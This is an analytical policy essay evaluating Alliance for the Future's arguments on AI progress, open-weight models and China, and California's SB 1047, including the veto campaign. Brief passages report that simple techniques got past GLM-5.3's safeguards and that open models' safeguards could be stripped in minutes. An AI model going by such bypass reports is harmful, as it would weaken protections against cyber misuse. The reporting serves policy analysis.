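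In From the New World's *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, Chau considered the fear that AI systems will improve AI research so fast that progress runs away within weeks. He put the probability at "far less than 0.01%," arguing that every research field in history has reached diminishing returns. He noted that microscopes and particle accelerators also helped scientists do better science, and that companies reinvest what they earn, but neither has led to unlimited growth.

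A historical record can't support a probability as low as 0.01%. If something has failed to happen in *n* comparable cases, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance of it happening in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2). To reach 0.01%, Chau would need about 10,000 separate fields of research that are similar to AI in the relevant way. Other fields differ from AI because their instruments, such as microscopes, have not replaced the scientists who use them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, feedback could outpace diminishing returns. Progress can speed up even as discoveries get harder, provided the supply of artificial researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

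Chau also relied on the state of the technology when he wrote. He saw no evidence that AI was close to directing its own research, and said the best systems struggled with cosmetic changes to software. That assessment is now badly out of date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a test in which the company's newest model built a simulator of human walking, ran experiments, diagnosed failures and refined the controller over 167 missions. The simulated person went from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. Chau treated research of this kind as remote, though it is still far from runaway self-improvement.

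Even at his own figure of 0.01%, the expected loss from a $10 trillion catastrophe is $1 billion, twenty times the cost of the imaginary rule. AFTF could fairly object that anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, and that this rule might not reduce the danger at all. It could also count the benefits that a slower industry would delay, such as new medicines, which would raise the cost well above $5 a person. But a tenfold error in the cost would change the result much less than the gap between Verdon's "zero or near zero" and the 5% or more that many AI researchers have given in surveys for an outcome as bad as human extinction.

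### Licenses, incumbents and free speech

Compliance costs usually burden small companies more than large ones. A requirement that costs $1 million takes half the revenue of a startup with $2 million in sales, but only a thousandth of the revenue of a company with $1 billion. AFTF therefore treats new agencies and licensing schemes as regulatory capture. It pointed out to the White House that Google, Microsoft and Amazon grew without needing a license to innovate.

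This is AFTF's strongest argument against strict licensing, where a developer needs permission to begin. It is much weaker against lighter duties that apply only to very expensive models, because those duties wouldn't affect a startup that can't afford to train one. Large companies may also profit from having no rules, if someone else bears the cost when their products cause harm.

If courts accepted AFTF's free speech argument, it would block some rules regardless of their merits. AFTF reasons that restricting the distribution of models restricts the distribution of software, which the First Amendment protects, and it cites 1990s litigation over encryption code. Courts in that period accepted that source code can be speech, but they also allowed the government to regulate what code does when it runs. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked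 copy-protected DVDs.

Constitutional protection is harder to argue for model weights than for source code, because no human wrote the numbers and nobody can read them as an argument. Chau said experts had told him that code and data would be protected, and that weights were more disputed but likely to be protected too. He said he would oppose limits on publishing weights even if the courts disagreed.

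### Open-weight models and China

AFTF's practical case for open-weight models starts from the high cost of training. The manifesto put the hardware needed for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, at tens of millions of dollars. Once someone has paid for that, others can adapt the model without repeating the expense, including talented engineers without money or institutional backing. Chau also expected outsiders to find and fix flaws, and a variety of developers to produce models with different political views.

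In 2025 AFTF added a warning about China. Many businesses need models that they can customize or run on their own machines, and Chinese companies were becoming the main suppliers. Those models answer sensitive political questions in ways acceptable to the Chinese Communist Party. AFTF called it dangerous to restrict American open models when other countries did not restrict theirs.

The joint House report, which the committees' Republican chairs released on November 20, 2026, bears out the prediction about demand. American companies have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as capable as the best American systems. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has spent at least $5,000 in computing and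 operating costs on each of 25 Chinese model families it has deployed. Neither company paid the Chinese developers anything. AFTF promised access on those terms, although much of the benefit has gone to large corporations.

The report gives less support to AFTF's remedy. No American law stopped developers from releasing open weights in these years, yet the chairs found no American alternative that could compete on price and performance. They blame Chinese state investment, subsidized computing, developers willing to run heavy losses, and fraudulent accounts used to copy the abilities of American models. AFTF also suggests that agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, should encourage open models, which fits the problem better because light regulation does not remove a rival's subsidies. The chairs also call for a national effort to build an American alternative.

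The chairs also want restrictions. They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, and they propose an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models a product contains. These rules would apply to models whether or not anyone had misused them. They are awkward for AFTF, which told the White House both that the technology itself "is neutral" and that models are largely carriers of the culture they come from. If a model can carry the views of the Chinese state into an American product, it is reasonable to regulate the model.

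Outsiders may also find fewer flaws than hoped, because they can't inspect a downloaded model's weights line by line like ordinary source code. They can still uncover some facts about a model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an independent developer worked it out.

### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

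Open-weight models have also become good at hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. This is close to what Verdon hoped for when he said that open models trailing only slightly would prevent a monopoly. The short gap also gives defenders only about half a year before anyone can download the same abilities. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

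Moonshot tried to address this before release by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 with a plan to release the full weights by November 4. It also trained an unfiltered version. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of tasks and the filtered version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

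A developer can therefore act before any user has misused a model, which AFTF's analogies to knives and email barely account for. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and anyone who downloads the model still gets a far better hacking tool than its predecessor. The maker of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can add safeguards later or cut off a criminal's account. Moonshot can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and those people may be able to train some of the missing skill back in.

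One company's restraint also does little if its rivals don't share it. DeepSeek's competing open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker can use that one instead. This is the best evidence for AFTF's view that restrictions on American developers would leave dangerous abilities available from abroad. It is also a reason to want common standards, which one company's voluntary filtering cannot provide. An American law could require developers to filter training data, a stage where AFTF has already accepted that regulation may belong, but it would have little power over a developer in China.

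## Was Alliance for the Future right about what SB 1047 would do?

AFTF's first big campaign was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have regulated the developers of the largest AI models before anyone had misused them. Chau, who wrote the group's main criticisms, correctly identified two faults in the spring text, which legislators fixed in June. He also had good reason to worry about the bill's effect on open-weight models. But the bill would not have jailed developers for failing to foresee misuse, and its new state office could not have arrested or prosecuted anyone.

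State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions between then and when it passed in late August. Some of Chau's claims were therefore accurate about one version but wrong about the next.

### How the bill worked

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models," which were those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect similar performance. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimates that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations.

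The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; and other threats of comparable severity. A model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to cause such a harm and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

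A developer would have gone through these steps:

1. Before training, it could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability.
2. Without an exemption, it had to protect the model from theft, build a way to shut it down, follow official guidance and write a safety protocol that specified its tests. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
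3. After training, it had to test the model, and could claim the exemption then if the results were good enough.
4. Before releasing a model without an exemption, it had to adopt reasonable safeguards against critical harm, including harm done with modified copies. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.
5. After that, it had to certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

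Under SB 1047, a developer would not have needed the state's permission at any step. It would have sent its certificates to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in California's Department of Technology, and the attorney general could have sued over violations.

| | April 16 | July 3 | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Same as July |
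| When modifying a covered model creates a new one | Never | At 3×10^25 operations | At 3×10^25 operations, if the cost is also over $10 million |
| Main safety standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Exemption | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight body | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | A nine-member Board, with no Division |
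| Lying in a certificate | Perjury, a felony | Perjury, a felony | Civil liability |

The final text also required developers to publish a redacted copy of their safety protocol and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that reasonable care is an old legal standard that already applied to AI developers under ordinary injury law. The change to this standard probably made the bill less strict and more predictable.

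The August amendments also changed when the state could act. Under the April version, the attorney general could seek fines for any violation, but could seek injunctions only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The bill the California Legislature passed applied that condition to fines for safety violations and no longer applied it to injunctions. Brookings says the attorney general could not sue until critical harm had occurred or was imminent, which is true of those fines but seems too broad for the bill as a whole.

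### Did legislators rush the bill?

In late April 2024, while Chau was attacking the bill on X, its opponents there spread a claim that legislators had "fast tracked" it. The legislative record contradicts this. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a 38-page analysis, was ready for a hearing on April 2, almost eight weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The analysis also marks the bill "Urgency: No," but this is weak evidence because a California urgency bill takes effect immediately rather than moving through committees faster.

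The bill's dates are better evidence. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records another committee vote on April 23, after which the bill went to the Senate's appropriations committee. On May 6 that committee placed it on the suspense file, which holds costly bills for a later decision, and scheduled the next hearing for May 16. The full Senate voted on May 21, close to the usual deadline for a bill to leave its first house, and the Assembly took until August 28. Chau did not use the claim in his longer essay on the bill.

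### Would developers have gone to jail?

In that essay, published in From the New World after the Senate vote, Chau made his most alarming claim, that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used." He had already said in a thread on X that it would make a paperwork mistake a felony.

The spring bill did create a risk of prison for developers who lied in their certifications. The April 8 version required developers to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, why a model qualified as safe. The April 16 amendments extended that penalty to the yearly certificates of compliance. Developers who did the compliance work would therefore also have signed under penalty of perjury, although Chau presented perjury as a risk of applying for an exemption and a large amount of compliance work as the alternative.

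But perjury in California means willfully stating as true something known to be false, so a developer who honestly predicted that a model was safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed it. In a public reply to two of the bill's opponents, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener wrote that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." The bill also made allowance for developers who claimed the exemption before training and were mistaken in good faith. They would have counted as complying if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

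Chau cited a Senate appropriations estimate that incarcerating people under the wider perjury rule could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate shows that fiscal analysts thought prosecutions were possible, but it doesn't show that a wrong forecast would have been a crime.

AFTF could have made a more defensible objection. Testing AI models was an immature science, and an executive asked to sign a certificate might have feared that a prosecutor would later treat an honest judgment as a lie. Brookings reports that some critics worried about an ambitious prosecutor doing this, though it adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are even rarer. That fear might have made companies more cautious than legislators intended, even if nobody went to prison. Chau's actual claim was false, and legislators removed the perjury penalty in August anyway.

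### Did the Frontier Model Division have police powers?

Brookings quotes an unnamed critic as saying the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for doing AI research. Chau's essay does not use that phrase, and he may not have been the critic. He wrote that "unelected bureaucrats" would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability and change regulatory standards at will."

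Under the April text, the Division could review certificates and publish summaries of them, advise the attorney general about possible violations, accredit outside auditors, publish anonymized incident reports and charge fees to cover its costs. It could not arrest, search or prosecute anyone, so the claim about police powers was false. Chau's claim about directing criminal liability was also false, because the Division could advise the attorney general on civil cases but could not decide whom to charge with a crime.

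He was closer to the truth about standards. The spring bill required developers to implement "all covered guidance," which included guidance from the Division, and their safety protocols had to meet any further criteria the Division set. An office that writes guidance companies must follow is making rules. But "at will" was an exaggeration, because the guidance had to be necessary to prevent unreasonable risks from models with hazardous capabilities.

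In June, legislators gave the Division the power to change the computing threshold starting in 2027, which Chau could also have criticized. The privacy committee answered that the Division would have to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and that only the legislature could change the $100 million minimum. Under the final bill, the Government Operations Agency would set the thresholds instead, subject to the Board's approval. The bill also required developers to "consider" official guidance, which resolved most of Chau's complaint.

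### Would the bill have caught startups?

In his claim about startups, Chau argued that computing was getting cheaper, so more companies would cross the 10^26 threshold each year without spending more. He also said that the bill's clause on similar performance would cover a startup with a more efficient model even below that threshold.

He was right on both points about the text that the Senate passed. In that version, the performance standard stayed fixed at what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. The figures are illustrative, and they leave out any fall in the price of computing itself:

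| Year | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from 2024 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2026 | 1.1×10^25 | $11 million |
| 2028 | 1.2×10^24 | $1.2 million |

A clause meant for the richest laboratories would have applied to ordinary startups within a few years. Chau overstated one detail when he wrote that a model would qualify by matching performance on "any" of several benchmarks. The bill referred to benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance, so a small model that excelled at one task would not have qualified. But he was right to complain that the bill named no benchmarks.

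Supporters could point to the exemption, which a startup could claim if its model was weaker on all the relevant benchmarks than an already exempt model, and no more capable in general. That would have helped companies well behind the leaders, as long as a leading company had gotten an exemption first. But Chau had in mind a startup whose model was as good as the leaders' models, and the exemption would not have helped that startup.

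On June 5 the California Legislature dropped the performance clause and added the $100 million cost test. Brookings says legislators added the test because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the bill. That risk was one of the two faults Chau had identified.

The cost test also reversed the effect of falling prices. If the price of computing halves, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and no longer qualifies, and reaching $100 million takes 2×10^26 operations. By July the law firm Orrick (2024) was describing the bill as a substantial burden on those training "the most powerful and well-funded" models. Chau's essay is undated and doesn't mention the cost test. If he published it before June 5, he described the bill accurately, but if he published it later, his main argument about startups was already out of date.

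### Open-weight models and the dispute between Ball and Mowshowitz

Chau also wrote that the bill deliberately targeted open source. Earlier in 2024, Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, had called the bill an effort to strangle AI and said it would outlaw open models. Ball also objected that it adopted the precautionary principle, the idea that a developer must show something is safe before going ahead.

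Mowshowitz read the bill line by line and replied that no open-weight model was yet large enough to qualify, except possibly a Llama 3 model that Meta was still training. Meta later reported that it had used 3.8×10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3 model, well under the bill's threshold. He added that most open models are adaptations of someone else's, and that the bill put no duties on the people who adapted them. He also said that developers had to rule out hazards only if they wanted to claim an optional exemption, and that they could adopt safeguards instead.

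Mowshowitz read the text more accurately as it applied in 2024, but Ball identified a real difficulty for future models. The bill would have required reasonable safeguards against critical harm even from modified copies, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot control.

Even the privacy committee, which supported the bill, doubted that developers could meet this duty. The June version made the original developer responsible for a modified model until someone had used 3×10^25 operations to change it, almost a third of the computing needed for the smallest covered model. The committee compared this threshold with leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. OpenAI said its models' behavior could start to change after about 200,000 tokens of extra training, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported total. According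 to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He expected that if open models kept improving and nobody found a way to make their safeguards last, the bill might eventually limit how capable a released model could be. He thought that was reasonable because people should not release models that could cause mass casualties. Ball and AFTF thought that protection against a danger they considered speculative did not justify losing open models. By this point the two sides disagreed more about how likely the danger was than about what the bill would do. AFTF was right that the bill would have burdened the largest open models more than closed ones, but most open-source developers would have had no duties under it.

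The shutdown requirement caused similar confusion. Some critics thought it would force developers to shut down copies on other people's computers. The April text covered only copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession," which would normally exclude copies that others had downloaded. The June 20 amendments made this less clear. One clause limited the rule to copies "controlled by a developer," but another listed "a covered model" without that limit. The committee told the open-source community to "rest easy," but legislators didn't correct the wording until August.

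### Chau's email example

Chau argued that the bill could make an innocent developer liable for a crime if its AI model wrote a simple email of introduction and a criminal added a link to malware. His reason was that the bill's definition of a derivative model included a model combined with other software. The AI researcher Quintin Pope had raised nearly the same case in April.

Chau quoted the definition correctly, but the developer was liable only if several other conditions were met. The program that wrote the emails had to be a covered model, which a small program built for that task would not be. Even if the criminal used a very large general-purpose model, malware that stole $20 million from a company would fall far below the $500 million threshold, and an ordinary company may not be critical infrastructure. Many unrelated frauds that added up to $500 million would not obviously qualify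 either, because the spring version of the bill required cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in one incident or several related ones.

Suppose the malware shut down a power grid and caused $600 million in damage. The harm would be large enough, but it would also have to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. Anyone can write a short email, so the model's part in the attack would fail that test. The attorney general would also have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties, for example by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards.

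A harder case is a model that writes a million convincing emails, each tailored to a different employee of the electricity company. A court might decide that this made the attack significantly easier. Mowshowitz saw a related problem with measuring difficulty against having no covered model at all. If covered models became part of ordinary office work, criminals would find everything harder without them, including routine tasks such as payroll. He proposed comparing a model with others known to be safe, and the June 5 text included a similar change.

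The August text addresses Chau's example almost directly. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause the harm. It also narrows the cyberattack category to models that conduct an attack or give precise instructions for one, and a model that writes a friendly email does neither. It would be difficult to win a case by arguing that the malware needed the email to reach its victim and that the attack belonged under other harms of comparable severity. Chau had found loose drafting, but the spring text did not have the result he described.

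### A startup that modifies an open-weight model

The other fault Chau identified was in how the bill treated companies that build on someone else's model. Under the spring text, a modified copy remained a derivative model no matter how much work went into it. A company could take a small open model, spend a billion dollars training it further, and leave the original developer with the legal duties. Chau and Askonas, the AFTF board member, both pointed this out in April, and Brookings lists it among the bill's real problems.

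Mowshowitz also agreed, and suggested moving responsibility to the new developer once it had used perhaps 25% as much computing power as the original developer. The June 5 text set the threshold at 25%. Later in June, legislators replaced that with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, and in August they added the $10 million minimum.

Suppose a startup modifies an open-weight model that took 1.2×10^26 operations and $120 million to train, or $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, $5 million buys the startup 5×10^24 operations, and $15 million buys 1.5×10^25. The table shows whether the startup would have become the developer of a new covered model at that price and at lower computing prices.

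| What the startup spends | Operations | April 16 | July 3 | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5×10^24 | No | No | No |
| $15 million | 1.5×10^25 | No | No | No |
| $15 million, at half the price | 3×10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $5 million, at a tenth of the price | 5×10^25 | No | Yes | No |

The startup would have had no duties in the first two cases under any version of the bill. Brookings describes the final bill as covering models altered "for over $10 million," which omits the computing requirement. In this example, the startup that spends $15 million exceeds the dollar threshold but uses only half the required operations.

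The last row shows why the $10 million minimum mattered. Under the July text, a startup with a $5 million project could have become a regulated developer if prices fell. The minimum, which legislators added in August, prevented that however far prices fell.

The startup might still have suffered indirectly. Chau warned that companies would have fewer models to modify if large developers stopped releasing them for fear of being responsible for other people's changes. His warning follows from the bill's duties on original developers, and after June it was his best argument about startups. The bill never took effect, so it is unknown how many companies would have held models back.

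The August text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy modified with up to 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, this covers the $15 million version but not the $5 million one, unless someone combined the cheaper version with other software. Legislators probably meant to keep the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, since those are the easiest way to remove safeguards. A court might have read the clause that way, but the wording favored the developer.

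### Did the August amendments abolish the Division in name only?

Wiener announced the last major amendments on August 15. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* credits many of them to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, advertised the "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division." Chau replied in From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the division was "eliminated in name only" and that legislators had merely renamed it the Board of Frontier Models.

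The June amendments had already created the Board to supervise the Division, so the Board was not the Division under a new name. In August, legislators removed the Division and enlarged the Board from five members to nine, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. Developers would now send their statements of compliance to the attorney general.

But some of the Division's work continued elsewhere. The Government Operations Agency would write rules on thresholds and audits, and the Board would have to approve changes to the definition of a covered model. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also says that the bill no longer created a new agency but kept a Board with a role in guidance, thresholds and audits. The sponsor's headline was literally true but didn't mention the oversight that remained. Chau was right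 that state oversight had survived, but wrong that only the name had changed.

Chau also accused Wiener of holding back basic improvements until August to control the story, and said a sincere author would have made them in April. Legislators amended the bill three times in April, and in June they fixed the faults Chau had identified in the rules on efficient and modified models. His complaint has some merit in the case of the perjury penalty, which stayed in the bill until August.

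Chau admitted that the bill had improved on criminal liability, but said that instead of arresting researchers for publishing open-source models, the bill would only fine them "enough to bankrupt any individual or small company." No version made it a crime to publish a model. The August text limited fines for safety violations to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $12 million and $36 million for a model with a computing cost of $120 million. Courts could also award damages. These sums would ruin most individuals, but only someone who had spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million modifying one, could have been liable for them.

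### What happened to the 10^26 threshold

Chau made one testable prediction. He wrote that if models kept growing at the same rate, the bill would probably apply to at least one model released within a year and to "a wide range of models in roughly four years."

The first half probably came true. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used several times 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. xAI had raised billions of dollars by then, so it was the kind of company Wiener had said he wanted to regulate.

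The second half runs until 2028, but early evidence from Anthropic counts against it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which is also a reason for caution about the Grok 3 figure. Anthropic's record doesn't establish what its rivals did, but if a leading developer mostly stayed below the threshold two and a half years after Chau wrote, it seems unlikely that the threshold would have caught many startups by then.

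Chau expected models to cross the threshold as they grew larger, but Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports Chau's other argument, about efficient models. Under the spring text, the performance clause would probably have covered those Claude models and a growing number of cheaper models from smaller companies.

The same record is awkward for the bill's supporters. The final text would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, although they were far more capable than anything available when legislators wrote it. The privacy committee had foreseen that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, so it wanted regulators to be able to change the computing threshold. But the first update was not due until January 1, 2027, and regulators could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, which protected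 startups but would also have excluded a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

California kept a computing threshold in SB 53, the narrower AI transparency law it passed in 2025, but added a test based on company size. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. Those that reach only the computing threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The revenue test keeps startups out of the stricter rules however cheap training becomes, the protection Chau said SB 1047 lacked. It does not extend the law to powerful models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

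## Did its campaign help bring about the SB 1047 veto?

AFTF probably made little difference to Governor Newsom's decision to veto SB 1047 in September 2024. Chau helped spread alarm about the bill on X that spring, and his claims reached enough people that the bill's defenders felt they had to answer them. But trade associations had registered their opposition before he began, and nothing in the public record suggests that Newsom listened to AFTF. The people most likely to have influenced him were wealthy donors, well-known academics and members of Congress from his own party.

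### AFTF's campaign

Chau's essay against the bill, in From the New World, links to two of his threads on X. He posted them on April 28 and May 20, 2024, according to the timestamps encoded in their post IDs. The second date was the day before the full Senate voted.

Around the time of the first thread, AFTF published a call to action and an impact analysis by Chau. Mowshowitz quotes both in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* In the call to action, AFTF claimed that the Frontier Model Division, the state office the bill would have created, would have "police powers" and could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research." So AFTF did make the "police powers" claim that Brookings later rebutted without naming anyone. In the impact analysis, Chau wrote that the bill concentrated power, "even military power," in the Division, although the Division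 could not even issue a fine.

Chau also took his case to the libertarian magazine Reason, where his author page, *Brian Chau*, lists an article headlined "California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill." After the Senate vote, he told his newsletter readers that his fourth AI Bloomers gathering in Washington would be the last for some time because he would be "off in California." It is unclear whom he met there. A private conversation with a legislator or the governor's staff could have mattered and left no trace.

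In September, Chau signed *Open Letter*, which asked Newsom to veto the bill. It had 228 signatures by the middle of the month, though a few people had signed twice. The first three signers are computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley. Verdon is listed 21st, as head of Extropic, and Chau is listed 102nd, for AFTF. Verdon told the governor that regulatory ambiguity would paralyze small startups. Chau asked him to protect open research and the "open distribution of cutting-edge software."

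AFTF does not appear on the lists where legislators would have looked for its position on SB 1047. Groups that want a California committee to count them for or against a bill register a position, and the committee's staff print their names. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, written for the April 2 hearing, does not list AFTF, but Chau had not yet posted his first thread. AFTF is also absent from the 19 opponents that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed for June 18, seven weeks after that thread. The California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association had both registered by then.

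This suggests that AFTF was not working through the formal process, at least by then. It doesn't show that the group lacked influence, because a16z, Y Combinator, Meta and Google are also missing from the June list. Chamber of Progress, an established lobby, did count AFTF as an ally. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists AFTF with a16z under "Industry Groups," although AFTF claims to speak for ordinary users.

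### Who raised the alarm first?

Others had objected before Chau. Dean Ball had attacked the bill in February, and nine trade associations had registered their opposition by April 2, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies. Their language was sometimes at least as strong as AFTF's. In its April letter, Chamber of Progress (2024), another technology trade association, argued that one provision alone would halt the development of covered models, and that this seemed to be the bill's real aim.

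Mowshowitz wrote that the bill had received relatively little attention, despite articles in the San Francisco Chronicle and The Washington Post, until objections "exploded across Twitter and Substack" within a single week at the end of April. Chau's thread appeared that week, and Answer.AI, a research company co-founded by the programmer Jeremy Howard, published a critical response a day later, on April 29. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, attacked the clause that covered smaller models with similar performance. Two prominent venture capitalists spread a false claim that open-source developers would be liable if a model repeated dangerous facts that anyone could find on Google.

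Chau may well have helped set this off, and it is the best case for AFTF's influence, but the evidence is mostly timing. Howard's main complaint was that the bill's definitions were too broad, and Chilson's was that it would protect big companies from competition. Neither needed Chau to point these things out. Many of those angry that week were reacting to the false report that legislators had fast-tracked the bill.

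Other people did repeat Chau's claim that the bill's drafters "literally specify that they want to regulate models capable of competing with OpenAI," and Mowshowitz scolded them for it without naming them. Otherwise, the clearest cases of anyone repeating AFTF's words are in rebuttals, by Mowshowitz in May and Brookings in the summer.

People in Sacramento did notice the outcry as a whole. By May 20, the bill's supporters were publicly denying that it was on a fast track. In June, the privacy committee's staff complained that the bill had generated "a great deal of commentary, consternation, and misconception," and set out to correct the record. But the outcry doesn't seem to have changed any votes. The next committee passed the bill 5–0, and the full Senate passed it 32–1. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, had not lowered their estimate of the bill's chances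 that week either.

The online critics probably had more effect on the bill's wording. Quintin Pope, Askonas and others on X spotted the loophole for heavily modified models, and legislators closed it in June after Mowshowitz proposed a fix. Askonas is on AFTF's board, so the group can claim a small share of the credit, though he may have been speaking only for himself. But if the change affected the bill's prospects at all, it would have made the bill easier to pass.

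### The larger opponents and the votes

From June onward, opponents with far more standing took over the public argument. Y Combinator organized a letter from more than 130 startup founders, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and Meta, Microsoft and Google each sent legislators long letters. By mid-July, Fortune (2024) described a fierce debate, with opponents including a16z, Y Combinator and the famous AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun of Meta. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that more than a million people had viewed Ng's post against the bill on X.

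Senator Wiener probably chose to answer the opponents who worried him. On July 1 he wrote to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) about its public comments, and the firm replied on August 2 that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). On its podcast, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, the firm argued that the computing threshold would soon cover small developers, much as Chau had argued.

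In August the opposition spread to Wiener's own party. Li wrote in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and "little tech," an argument that CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, relayed approvingly to its members. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, came out against the bill, followed by other California Democrats in Congress and by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that legislation on national security risks, such as the spread of biological and nuclear weapons, was a matter for the federal government (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

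The votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Vote or decision | What opponents had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary, 9–0 | Nine trade associations had registered |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization, 11–0 | |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations, 5–0 | Chau's first thread and the outcry on X |
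| May 21 | Full Senate, 32–1 | Chau's second thread, the day before |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy, 8–0 | 19 groups had registered |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary, 9–1 | Y Combinator's letter and a16z's public criticism |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations, 11–3, with major amendments | Li's article, Lofgren's opposition and a16z's letter |
| August 28 | Full Assembly, 48–16 | Pelosi's and OpenAI's opposition |
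| August 29 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30–9 | |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | The open letter with Chau's signature |

Reported counts of the Assembly vote differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave it as 41–9, probably because members can add their votes after the first tally.

Most of the growth in "no" votes came after the large opponents had become involved, but they still lost by wide margins in both houses. The August amendments persuaded Anthropic but few of the bill's committed opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) of August 23 told legislators that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. Four days later, a coalition sent Newsom a letter, published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). It granted that supporters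 had made their amendments in good faith but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models. AFTF was not among the letter's eight signers.

This left the decision with Governor Newsom. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. The legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980. A campaign could therefore succeed by persuading only Newsom, and could have failed even after changing dozens of legislators' minds.

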